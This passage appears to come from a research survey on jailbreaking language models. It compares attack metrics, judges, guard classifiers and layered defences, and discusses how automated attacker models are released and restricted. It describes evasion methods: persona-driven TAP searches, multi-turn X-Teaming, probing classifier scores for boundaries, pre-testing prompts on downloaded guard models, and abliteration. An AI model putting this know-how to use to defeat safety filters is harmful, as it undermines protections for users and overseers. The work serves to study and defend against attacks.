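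$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\;\max_{n,v}\,I(Q_{d,n,v})$$

where *D* is the set of harmful requests, *n* counts repeated attempts, *v* counts variants of the attack, and *I* is 1 if the judge finds that attempt *Q* worked and 0 if not. Taking the maximum makes this a success rate per request. An attack with many variants gets fewer repetitions of each.

Their results also show why testing on one target model is not enough, even within a model family. One attack method jailbroke Llama 3 on 100% of requests and Llama 2 on 2%. Another jailbroke Llama 3 on 30% and Llama 2 on 97%.

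The judge should be a model that neither half of the framework trained against, ideally from a different developer, although even unrelated models share some errors. *Evolving Security in LLMs* (Shang and Wei, 2025) compared eight judges on 2,000 hand-labelled answers. Five general models that judged from instructions were right on 92% to 94% of answers. Llama Guard 3 was right on 80%, and OpenAI's moderation service on 64%, because it caught only 23% of the harmful answers. But the general models sometimes gave no usable verdict, as Llama-3.1-8B did for 6.2% of answers. Some models refused to discuss the most extreme content, so leaving out answers without a verdict may remove the most harmful ones from the test.

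### What "architecture" means

Researchers who say they tested "across architectures" usually mean across model families such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. These differ in size, training data and safety training, but most share one basic design, a transformer that reads text from left to right and predicts the next token. Shang and Wei use "architecture" even more loosely, treating open and commercial models as different architectural types. They studied ten Llama, Mistral and GPT models and concluded that newer versions are not necessarily safer than older ones. This finding reveals little about how design affects safety, because training also changed between versions.

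Some models differ more in design. An encoder, such as Google's BERT, reads the whole text in both directions and turns it into numbers, from which a small final layer computes a label. It is usually much smaller than a generative model and does not write answers. Few studies directly compare encoders with generative models.

#### Known and novel jailbreaks

*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) compares BERT with simpler classifiers on about 1,500 jailbreaks and 13,700 ordinary prompts. Over 30 training runs, a BERT model retrained for the task missed 1.7% of jailbreaks on average. The best classifier based on word frequencies missed 4.2%. When the researchers left BERT unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output, the classifier missed 19% to 27%, more than any word-based classifier. BERT gave both the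 best and the worst results, so its training mattered more than its design.

They then left out one kind of jailbreak at a time and tested the retrained BERT on it. It missed between 0% and 8% of the jailbreaks in each of the five left-out kinds, and did worst on the kind that least resembled the others. This is encouraging, but the left-out kinds were probably not entirely new to the model. A classifier with an accuracy of just over 80% had sorted most of the jailbreaks into kinds, so some examples of the left-out kind may have stayed in the training data. The jailbreaks also came from shared collections, and the good score for word frequencies suggests that many contain telltale words. Kirch and colleagues' probes did far worse on held-out methods, though they had the harder task of predicting whether a jailbreak would succeed.

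#### Guarantees instead of tests

A test can show only that a classifier catches the prompts that someone tried. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, looked for proofs that would cover whole regions of possible inputs. They built classifiers from BERT, from GPT-2, an early generative model from OpenAI, and from Llama-3.1-8B. All three end in the same kind of formula as a linear probe, with weights *w* and a constant *b*. The researchers recorded the activations that feed this formula for 10,000 toxic texts and drew a tight box around them. The lowest score anywhere in a box is

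$$\sigma\Big(\sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i)+b\Big)$$

where $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the box's lower and upper limits for the *i*-th number. If even this score is above the classifier's threshold, the classifier flags everything in the box.

Suppose there are only two numbers, with *w* = (1, 2), *b* = 0 and a threshold of 0.5. If the first number ranges from 0.5 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1.5, the lowest score is *σ*(0.5), or 0.62, and the proof succeeds. If the second number can fall to −0.5, the lowest score is 0.38 and the proof fails.

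No classifier passed with either one large box or several smaller ones. Some of the toxic texts inside the boxes scored only 0.002 to 0.07, so the classifiers were already missing them, and a box that contains a missed text can't pass. Other points in a box may not correspond to any text.

Kezins and colleagues therefore also modelled the toxic activations as bell-shaped distributions and calculated how much of each distribution lies above the threshold. They used both a normal threshold and one low enough to catch all 100 toxic texts in a small test.

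| Classifier | Accuracy, normal threshold | Cloud covered, normal threshold | Cloud covered, low threshold | Harmless texts flagged, low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90% | 55% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 80% | 90% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.5% | 80% | 80% | 3% |

GPT-2 was the least accurate classifier but had the best coverage at the normal threshold. BERT reached full coverage only by flagging most harmless texts. For Llama, the two thresholds are the same. These differences don't show which design is safer, because the models also differ in size and training, and the clouds had different shapes. For Llama, the researchers had to use a simpler cloud that ignores how the activations vary together. The guarantee covers only the final formula and the modelled cloud. The texts were toxic remarks, not jailbreaks.

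### Matching models by behaviour

A company's name may be a poor guide to which models need the same defence. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compared 82 models from 24 providers by their answers. They asked every model the same *m* questions and used another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers. The distance between models *i* and *j* is

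$$D_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,\lVert \mu_i-\mu_j\rVert$$

where $\mu_i$ is the table of model *i*'s average answers, and the bars mean squaring every difference between the two tables, adding the squares and taking the root.

They then optimised prompt-based defences on some models and transferred them to others, without changing any model's weights. Taking the defence from the model with the most similar behaviour worked 4.1% better than taking it from a model by the same provider. The gain was modest but needed no extra testing, and three well-chosen source models were enough to cover the population.

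The same distances also help predict which models are vulnerable. Using 50 questions instead of 2,622, Helm and colleagues combined the distances with each model's results and identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with an average precision of 0.94. Harmless questions were about as informative as a typical set of harmful ones. This suggests building a test grid from target models that answer differently from one another, which may not mean choosing one from each company.

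### Retraining three models on the same attacks

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026) tests three model families by attacking them, retraining them and attacking them again. The retraining appeared to fail on one family. The attack builds on TAP, a method that revises prompts along several branches, and runs six TAP searches at once, each with its own fictional author and a small set of written strategies. In each round, an attacker model proposes three revisions of every surviving prompt. A filter removes those that have drifted from the harmful request, a judge scores the target's answers, and the ten best prompts continue. All six searches stop when one succeeds or after ten rounds.

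Across five attacker models, ordinary TAP broke OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on 41% to 94% of 50 requests, while the version with added strategies and personas broke it on 97% to 100%. When Llama-3.3-70B was the attacker, adding the strategies alone accounted for 34.7 points of the 39.6-point gain, and the personas mainly increased the number of successful prompts per request. The new version also used more queries, 90 per request instead of 56 with that attacker. GPT-OSS-120B was the target, wrote the personas and judged the results. Its verdicts agreed with one human's at a kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

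The researchers also tested every prompt, including the failed jailbreaks, on two guard models. Llama Guard 3 missed 29% to 55% of all prompts, depending on the attacker, but 66% to 96% of those that had broken GPT-OSS-120B. IBM's Granite Guardian missed 14% to 33% of all prompts and 64% to 87% of the successful ones. A jailbreak that gets past a model's own safety training is therefore much more likely than the average attempt to get past a separate classifier too, which limits how much protection the classifier adds.

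#### What the retraining achieved

Morasso and colleagues collected 300 prompts from the successful attacks, six for each request, and used them to train a small adapter for each of three models. With the adapter, each model learned to refuse and to name the harmful goal and the strategy. They then tested the models on 400 jailbreaks written by people and 400 ordinary instructions. The defending model is itself the detector, and it seems to flag a prompt by refusing it.

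| Model | Recall, before → after | Precision, before → after | Harmless prompts flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B | 0.36 → 0.99 | 0.95 → 0.92 | 2.0% → 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 → 0.86 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.3% → 0.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.26 → 0.99 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 1.5% → 5.8% |

These are the results at the end of training. Stopping earlier gave Granite a precision of 0.94 with the same recall. Morasso and colleagues write that recall reached 0.96 to 1.00 across the models, but Llama's recall never passed 0.86.

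They then attacked the retrained models with the same persona method. The last column below is the number of successful prompts divided by the number of queries, a rough measure of how often a single attempt worked.

| Defender | Attacker | Requests broken, before → after | Successes per 100 queries, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 100% → 75.9% | 7.5 → 0.29 |
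| | Granite 3.3 8B | 100% → 33.7% | 3.9 → 0.08 |
| | Granite 4.0 Tiny | 100% → 51.1% | 7.4 → 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 100% → 97.0% | 26.2 → 3.7 |
| | Granite 3.3 8B | 100% → 100% | 18.2 → 1.6 |
| | Granite 4.0 Tiny | 100% → 97.3% | 15.3 → 1.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7% → 14.0% | 0.98 → 0.03 |
| | Granite 3.3 8B | 48.7% → 8.0% | 0.19 → 0.02 |
| | Granite 4.0 Tiny | 61.3% → 31.3% | 0.27 → 0.08 |

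The results for Granite show that recall on a fixed set can be misleading. The retrained model caught 99% of the human jailbreaks, but an attacker that kept searching still broke it on 34% to 76% of requests. The defence may be weaker than even these figures suggest, because the retest probably used the same 50 requests as the training data.

#### Why Llama barely changed

The attack success rate on Llama fell by only 0 to 3 points, possibly because its adapter had half the rank of the others (16 instead of 32) and so had less capacity to change the model. Longer training would not have fixed this, since Llama's recall was 0.85 after 500 training steps and 0.86 after 2,500. A larger adapter might have, but the researchers did not try the same rank on all three models.

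The success rate per request also hides much of the improvement. Single attempts against Llama succeeded 7 to 12 times less often after retraining, similar to Qwen's 3- to 31-fold drop. But Llama was much easier to break to begin with, and even after retraining it was easier to break per query than the original Qwen. If each query has an independent 3.7% chance of success, 80 queries will produce at least one success about 95% of the time. The success rate per request therefore stays near 100% until the rate per query falls much further.

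Retraining may also have made Granite and Qwen more cautious in general. The training data had no harmless prompts, and both models then refused several times as many ordinary instructions as before, while Llama's refusal rate hardly changed. Some of Granite and Qwen's resistance to jailbreaks probably comes from refusing more prompts of every kind.

AdvGame sharply cut attack success on the same Llama model in most tests, so I would not conclude that Llama models are harder to protect. To separate the explanations, a tester would need to train adapters of equal size, tune each model to the same false positive rate, and report successes per query as well as per request.

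### Filters in a full pipeline

Most jailbreak tests leave out the classifiers that a commercial service may add to a model. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested the whole pipeline with ten attack methods, seven target models and six filters. They found that at least one filter could detect nearly every jailbreak method.

This is weaker than it sounds, because an operator must choose filters before knowing which attack will come. Blocking every prompt that any of the six filters flags would not work either, as the results on undisguised prompts show. The harmless prompts in this test covered the same subjects as the harmful ones.

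| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless counterparts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe, which reads the model's gradients | 97% | 12% |
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard, a small encoder from Meta | 100% | 100% |

PromptGuard flagged every harmless prompt, so its results in this test don't show that it can tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts. Without it, the claim rests mainly on o3, which let through at most 9% of the prompts from any attack on any model. But o3 took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per exchange.

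PromptGuard's result may come from how Xin and colleagues read its output. It has separate labels for jailbreaks and injected instructions. If the researchers counted both as harmful, PromptGuard would flag almost any prompt that tells the model to do something. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, described below, it did the opposite, letting through 94% of TAP's prompts and flagging few harmless ones.

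The attacks in the main test did not adapt to the filters. In a smaller experiment, Xin and colleagues ran TAP against Mistral-7B with OpenAI's moderation service checking the answers. When TAP ignored the filter and stopped at the first answer its judge scored as fully harmful, 28.4% of attacks succeeded. When it kept going until an answer also passed the filter, 88.3% did, compared with 97.6% without any filter. The average number of rounds rose from 2.0 to 3.4. They conclude that filters meaningfully increase the effort an attack takes, but a round or two more is little extra work for an automated attacker. They did not repeat the experiment with Llama Guard or o3, which might block more of these attacks.

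### Guardrails compared on nine attacks

Wang and colleagues' survey, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, tests 13 guardrails, counting different versions of the same guard separately. Of its nine attack methods, some use fixed prompts, some fit their prompts to the target model but not to the guard, and three revise their prompts in response to the guarded system. GPT-4o scored the answers for harmfulness, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer received the highest score.

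On Llama-3-8B, the average attack success rate was 23.7% without a guard. The best guard, GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before labelling a prompt, cut this to 13.5%. Most of the remaining successes came from X-Teaming, in which several models plan and revise a conversation. X-Teaming succeeded on 91% of requests without a guard and on 92% with GuardReasoner. GuardReasoner reduced the average for the other eight methods from 15.2% to 3.7%.

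No guard dealt well with X-Teaming. Twelve of the 13 left its success rate between 85% and 97%, and the other, a method that reads the model's gradients, left it at 64%. The three guards designed to read the whole conversation did no better. They reduced the success rate of a simpler multi-turn attack from 22.7% to between 10.7% and 22.3%. Llama Guard had missed only about 4% of the prompts aimed at GPT-4 models by Crescendo, the conversational attack in the full-pipeline test, but those prompts had not been adapted to the filter.

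SmoothLLM, a defence that changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a vote over the answers, raised the average attack success rate to 30.3%. This happened because the success rate of the simpler conversational attack rose from 22.7% to 89.3%.

False positives followed no simple pattern. One version of SelfDefend flagged 22.1% of harmless prompts that look harmful, the highest rate of any guard on that collection. A different guard had the highest rate on ordinary instructions, at 8.3%.

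Wang and colleagues also rank the guards by the average of five scores, for attack success, missed prompts, delay, memory and false positives. PromptGuard comes first, although it missed at least 94% of the prompts from five of the nine attacks. GuardReasoner's prompt-checking version comes last, although it has the lowest attack success rate. Two of the five scores reward low delay and low memory use, so an operator who cares mainly about safety would need different weights.

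### Combining defences

CASCADE, released in September 2026, tests combinations of defences. Luo and Han started with 19 attacks and 15 defences that check the prompt, modify it or check the answer. They grouped similar attacks, gave each group a fixed number of queries, and kept five attacks that worked well on undefended models. They then dropped the defences that most damaged ordinary answers, tested the rest, and combined the best ones across stages. The judge was the HarmBench classifier, which is not part of any defence.

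The table gives their three recommended combinations. The second column shows the average relative fall in attack success on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, the models they used to choose the combinations. The next two columns are for newer models and 200 requests, most of which were not in the first test.

| Combination | Vicuna and GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Harmless look-alikes refused | Added delay |
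|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two prompt classifiers, a change to the prompt, three answer classifiers | 97.4% | 100% | 96.3% | 7.6–8.0% | 2.16 s |
| Two prompt classifiers, two answer classifiers | 94.6% | 92.3% | 96.1% | 7.2–8.0% | 0.48 s |
| Two prompt classifiers | 86.7% | 90.4% | 84.8% | 1.2% | none |

The gains carried over to the newer models, which is good evidence that the combinations do not depend on quirks of Vicuna or GPT-3.5. The two measures of usefulness ranked the combinations differently, so a tester who used only one could pick the wrong combination. The pair of prompt classifiers refused the fewest harmless look-alikes, but it lowered the scores for ordinary answers by 6.3% and 10.1% on the newer models. The largest combination refused far more look-alikes but left those scores almost unchanged.

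Classifiers share some errors, as judges do. When each checked answers alone, Llama Guard reduced attack success to 33.0% of its original level and WildGuard reduced it to 29.2%. If their errors were independent, using both would leave 9.6%, but the pair left 16.3%. This calculation is rough because a request counts as broken if any of many attempts succeeds, but the result fits the overlap between GPT-OSS-120B and its guards in the persona study.

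Luo and Han's choice of attacks favours the defences. They picked attacks for their success on undefended models, so they may have dropped a method that is unremarkable there but good at evading classifiers. They acknowledge this and explain that testing every attack on every defence would cost too much. They also left out multi-turn conversations, where the guards in the nine-attack comparison were weakest. They excluded the strongest commercial models because almost every attack on them failed in trial runs and because providers may tighten the filters on accounts that keep breaking the rules.

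### False alarms in live traffic

Test sets usually contain about as many jailbreaks as harmless prompts, and real traffic does not. Suppose an operator screens 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks, with a classifier that has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It catches 950 jailbreaks and also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless prompts, which is 9,990 false alarms:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{950}{950+9{,}990}\approx 8.7\%$$

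About eleven of every twelve flagged prompts are harmless. The false positive rate would have to fall below 0.1% for even half of the flagged prompts to be jailbreaks.

At this base rate, the persona study's Granite model would catch 365 of the 1,000 jailbreaks before retraining and raise 19,980 false alarms. After retraining, it would catch 990 and raise 84,915 false alarms, for a precision of 1.2%, compared with 92% on the balanced test. Llama, which appeared to fail in the study, would catch 865 with 4,995 false alarms, a precision of about 15%. The Llama estimate is uncertain because it is based on only two wrongly flagged prompts out of 400. CASCADE's refusal rates of up to 8% can't be used in the same calculation because its prompts were chosen to look harmful, and most real prompts don't.

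Checking flagged prompts with a second classifier, as Anthropic's system does, can remove many false alarms. If the second classifier has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent of the first's, about 100 false alarms and 902 catches remain, and precision rises to 90%. If the two classifiers' mistakes have a correlation of 0.36, the lowest value measured between the sibling judges discussed earlier, about 3,660 false alarms and 920 catches remain, and precision is only 20%.

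## Misuse of automated jailbreak writers and limits on access

People who want harmful answers can use the same attacker models, attack collections and search programs that developers use to test their defences. How much a released tool helps them depends on which part of the system was released and which model they want to break.

### What each released part gives an attacker

The weights of a trained attacker help misusers the most, because they replace skill that a person would otherwise have to learn. Someone who downloads them can write jailbreaks where no company can read the requests or close the account. The attacker from Safety Self-Play can run on one good graphics card, yet it broke the much larger GPT-4o on more than half of requests. A large attacker can do more. OpenAI reports that in the rerun of the prompt injection competition, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while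 human red-teamers broke it in 13%.

An attacker model's weights become less useful as target models improve. For example, GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks and resists most of them. But anyone who has the weights can keep training the attacker against a new target, as long as they can query it.

A dataset of past attacks takes the least skill to use and goes out of date fastest. Anthropic's updated classifiers, for example, stopped nearly all replayed attacks. The same prompts may still work on a model that nobody has updated, and attackers can use them to develop new prompts. In 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*, researchers at the bank Capital One gave an automated attacker WildJailbreak, a public dataset built for safety training. The attacker learned which requests and tactics to combine, and it succeeded more than twice as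 often as when they were combined at random.

Search code connects an attacker model, a target and a judge, and runs the rounds of writing, scoring and revising. It has no attacking skill of its own. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which one such toolkit, HackAgent, ran four families of attack against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests. The AI Security Lab at AI4I released HackAgent openly. A person who downloads a toolkit like this still has to pay for the queries and needs an attacker model that will write jailbreaks. A provider may also notice thousands of harmful requests from one account.

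#### A visible classifier score

Attackers can use the scores from a classifier that detects jailbreak prompts to improve their attacks. Suppose a service blocks every prompt that scores above 0.5, and an attacker rewrites a prompt and lowers its score from 0.98 to 0.70. The service blocks both versions. If it also reveals the scores, the attacker knows to keep the second version and work on it further. If it reveals only that it blocked them, the attacker can't tell which version came closer to passing.

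Llama Guard and several other guard models are free to download, so if an operator puts an unmodified copy in front of a chatbot, attackers can practise on the same model. They can test thousands of prompts on their own copy and send the service only those that pass. They could also train a generator on the guard model's probabilities, as DuoGuard's developers did to improve their classifier.

Evidence suggests that seeing a classifier's scores helps attackers in practice. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, testers from the US and UK governments found weaknesses faster when they could see the classifiers' scores. Anthropic's automated attacker, Anvil, can probe scores with tools that the company's previous system lacked. 智东西 reports that, with similar budgets, Anvil completed 118 of 124 hacking tasks and the older system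 completed 75. The older system also lacked tools for exploring complex strategies, so the scores may explain only part of the gap.

Hiding the score provides limited protection because attackers can still see which prompts the classifier blocks. More than 84% of Anvil's sessions included at least five attempts in a row to find the classifier's boundary.

### A defender that can still attack

When the attacker and defender share weights, a developer cannot release the defender without also releasing the attacker. Only the instructions decide which role the model plays, so someone who gives a deployed defender the attacker's instructions may get a working jailbreak writer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk in Self-RedTeam, writing that the attacker role in particular needs extra safeguards and that its attacks could work against less secure models.

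There is good evidence that models keep their attacking skill during training. Self-RedTeam's Qwen models almost never refused to attack, even late in training, and Safety Self-Play attacked GPT-4o with a model that had also learned to defend.

It is less clear whether an outsider could get a finished product to use its jailbreak-writing skill. Liu and colleagues report no test of this, and no other self-play paper seems to include one. A useful test would compare the finished defender with the original model, since ordinary models can already write some jailbreaks when prompted. It would also vary the instructions, because someone guessing them may get worse attacks than someone copying them from the released code.

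Safety training sometimes carries over to the attacker role and makes the model refuse to write attacks, but developers cannot count on this. Liu and colleagues compared two saved versions of their Llama model from about step 200, trained with the same random seed for choosing prompts. One refused to write attacks, and the other never refused.

They suggest three safeguards for anyone who deploys or shares such a model:

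- **A rule in the system prompt** that tells the model to refuse requests resembling the attacker's instructions. Liu and colleagues concede that this can't guarantee protection against sophisticated attempts, and a person who has downloaded the weights can simply delete the rule.
- **A classifier such as Llama Guard** that watches requests and answers. This is an awkward job for a classifier, because a good attacker's output is a harmful request that looks harmless. Self-RedTeam's attacker may be easier to catch than most, since it earned a bonus when WildGuard still recognised the disguised request as harmful.
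- **A use agreement** that people must accept before they download the model. It discourages careless users, and it gives little protection against someone who is prepared to lie.

A developer could also end training by teaching the model to refuse the attacker's instructions. Liu and colleagues do not list this among their safeguards, and a user could probably undo it with further training.

Other designs avoid the problem by separating the attacker from the defender. La Malfa and colleagues gave each role its own adapter, so a developer can release the defender's adapter and withhold the attacker's. AdvGame and GPT-Red use a separate model for each role.

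### What developers have released

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that adversaries cannot use the attacking ability it trained into the model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, writes that the company considers GPT-Red too dangerous to let anyone else near it, a stronger claim than OpenAI's own wording. OpenAI did publish a description, test results and some sample attacks. It also disclosed the weaknesses GPT-Red found in the office vending machine, and new safeguards for the machine are in testing.

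Scale AI found that a person who jailbreaks one model can then use it to jailbreak other models, as well as copies of itself. As attackers against GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a success rate of 93% and Gemini 1.5 Pro had 91%. The company published the method but withheld the prompts that turn a model into an attacker.

Academic groups often release their code, as Liu and colleagues did. They want researchers without much computing power to be able to use their kind of safety training. They planned to give access to the trained models only to people who accept a use agreement.

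| Project | Released | Held back or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, from OpenAI | Description, results, sample attacks | The model |
| Models that jailbreak models, from Scale AI | Method, selected parts of conversations | The prompts that create the attacker |
| Self-RedTeam, from Liu and colleagues | Code | Trained models, behind a use agreement |
| Capital One's attacker, described by Help Net Security | Method | Trained weights, for verified researchers only |
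| HackAgent, from AI4I | The toolkit | Nothing known |

Restricting access to the trained models does little if the code is public and training takes little compute. Self-RedTeam took about 2.25 to 3.5 hours to train on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A person with similar hardware could make a new attacker in an afternoon without accepting any agreement. GPT-Red's training run, however, was so large that few groups could repeat it even with the code.

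### The arguments over openness

Scale AI makes the most common argument for publishing, which is that its techniques are simple, similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and any dedicated team would eventually find them. If so, keeping them secret would leave developers less informed than attackers.

This argument applies to dedicated teams, but many people who want a harmful answer would not spend weeks developing a method. Withholding the prompts still hinders those people, and it hinders honest researchers less because they can rebuild the prompts from the published method.

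Defenders also need public attacks. Self-RedTeam's seeds came from WildJailbreak, which Capital One's researchers also gave to their attacker. Public code and weights also let other groups check results, as Paulus and colleagues did with Self-RedTeam. Outside researchers can't check GPT-Red's results this way unless OpenAI gives them access.

A third argument comes from ordinary software security, where researchers report flaws to the vendor and later publish them. Anthropic endorses this practice in its explanation of the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5. It says the security community has long held that such reports help defenders more than attackers, and that the US government takes a similar view.

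#### Where the comparison with software fails

Disclosing software flaws works because the vendor can usually fix them and send everyone the fix, but jailbreaks often have no such fix. OpenAI made its models far more resistant to one class of attack, but this took several releases and did not stop every attempt. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks lets a reviewer raise a rating if the jailbreak exploits a basic capability of the model and a fix would take a long time.

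Developers of open-weight models can publish safer versions but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on those copies today will still work in five years. Attacks can also work on models they weren't designed for. Capital One's researchers trained an attacker against one model and found that it worked on another without retraining, so publishing an attack on one company's model may expose a second company that had no warning.

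#### How much a release adds

Much of the disagreement comes down to what attackers could already do without the release. Anthropic's scale tries to measure this for individual jailbreaks, in cybersecurity only. It adds up scores for four things:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
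- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The total sets a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The same jailbreak today would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

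The same reasoning applies to attacker models. Open models without refusals and free search toolkits already exist, so another small attacker model adds little to what a determined person can do, while GPT-Red would add a great deal. OpenAI and the academic groups can therefore both be right despite making opposite choices.

The discoverability score is a reason to limit access to strong automated attackers. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero. Automated attackers such as Anvil can cut those months to days. Releasing a strong attacker therefore in effect publishes every jailbreak it can easily find, including those that no developer has seen yet.

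### Limits on who may attack

Developers can also limit who can use a capable model. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories, and its classifiers treat each one differently.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, red teaming, bug bounties, writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
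| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

"Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders need the skill. In this list, red teaming means simulating an attack on an organisation's computers, and none of the categories names writing jailbreaks against language models. Jailbreak writing raises the same difficulty, though, because an honest tester and a criminal can send identical requests. Anthropic says they differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, but a classifier that reads only the text cannot determine either.

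Anthropic set a wider "safety margin" for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. This blocks more harmful requests, but also many that Anthropic would prefer to allow.

#### Letting honest testers in

One way to reduce that drawback is to check who the user is. OpenAI planned a system of trusted partners so that only known groups could use its latest models for security work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. It did so because its models were improving quickly. GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% a few months later.

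Anthropic gave US and UK government testers still more access, including the classifier scores, pre-release prototypes of safeguards, and versions of its models ranging from fully protected to unprotected.

A bug bounty requires less trust because outsiders attack the product as it is. They report what they find privately, so the company can fix the problem before others learn about it. Anthropic runs a programme for Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks. Private reporting also keeps the discoverability score low on Anthropic's scale.

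Vetting can fail badly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a report by Anthropic on about 50,000 contractors who used its models without the biological weapons filters. Outside vendors screened them, and many of these vendors could not have stopped even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic plans for. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. Anthropic writes that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

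Companies also limit what they say about their defences. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some passages, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about the company's current protections. All full-time employees can read the complete version. The omissions make outside attacks harder, but they also prevent outside researchers from judging whether the missing plans are adequate.

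### An attacker with its own safeguards on

Anvil is built from copies of Claude, which would normally refuse or block much of this work. Anthropic tested the attacking copies with their safeguards left on. 智东西 reports that the safeguards blocked up to 97% of sessions, 85% at the first request. The 85% is more naturally read as a share of the blocked sessions, in which case about 82% of all sessions ended at the first request.

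This is good evidence that a person with an ordinary account could not easily run something like Anvil on Claude. It is weaker evidence that the safeguards would stop a determined attacker, because automated attackers make so many attempts. In one test, Anvil ran about 649 sessions averaging about 200 requests each. If 3% of those sessions got past the safeguards, an attacker would still have about 19 sessions and 3,900 requests, and Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests. This estimate is rough because the sessions that get past the safeguards may be the ones that attempt the least. The 97% is also the highest block rate, so the safeguards blocked fewer sessions in some settings.

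An attacker could also jailbreak a model and then use it to write jailbreak prompts, as Scale AI did. One success could produce many attacks on other models, so the safeguards on the model that writes the prompts matter as much as those on the target.

#### What the limits cost honest testers

The safeguards that stop criminals from running their own version of Anvil also stop honest researchers from doing so. Researchers at Anthropic can switch these safeguards off, but outsiders without special access cannot. Independent testers must therefore work by hand or use a weaker attacker, and may overestimate a defence's strength. In one cybersecurity test, two outside expert teams spent over 225 hours and 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. That result would be more reassuring if the testers had been able to use the best automated attackers.

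Verification helps organisations that a company can easily recognise, such as government institutes and established security firms. It helps students, independent researchers and small groups much less, though they also find jailbreaks.

#### Why open-weight models escape the limits

All of these limits depend on a company controlling access to the model. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no account for a company to verify or close. They can leave out the classifiers and remove the model's refusals through abliteration. The outside experts who tried Anthropic's hacking tasks had help from a less protected model in most of the successes they reported, so the limits on one model did not stop them from using another.

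Suppose 1,000 people ask a hosted model to write jailbreaks, and 20 of them mean harm. Blocking everyone turns away 980 honest testers. If 15 of the other 20 switch to an open-weight model, the block stops five people and leaves 15 with a weaker attacker. More capable models are stronger attackers, so how much weaker depends on the gap between hosted and open-weight models. If open-weight models catch up, the same block will still turn away the honest testers but will hinder the 15 much less.
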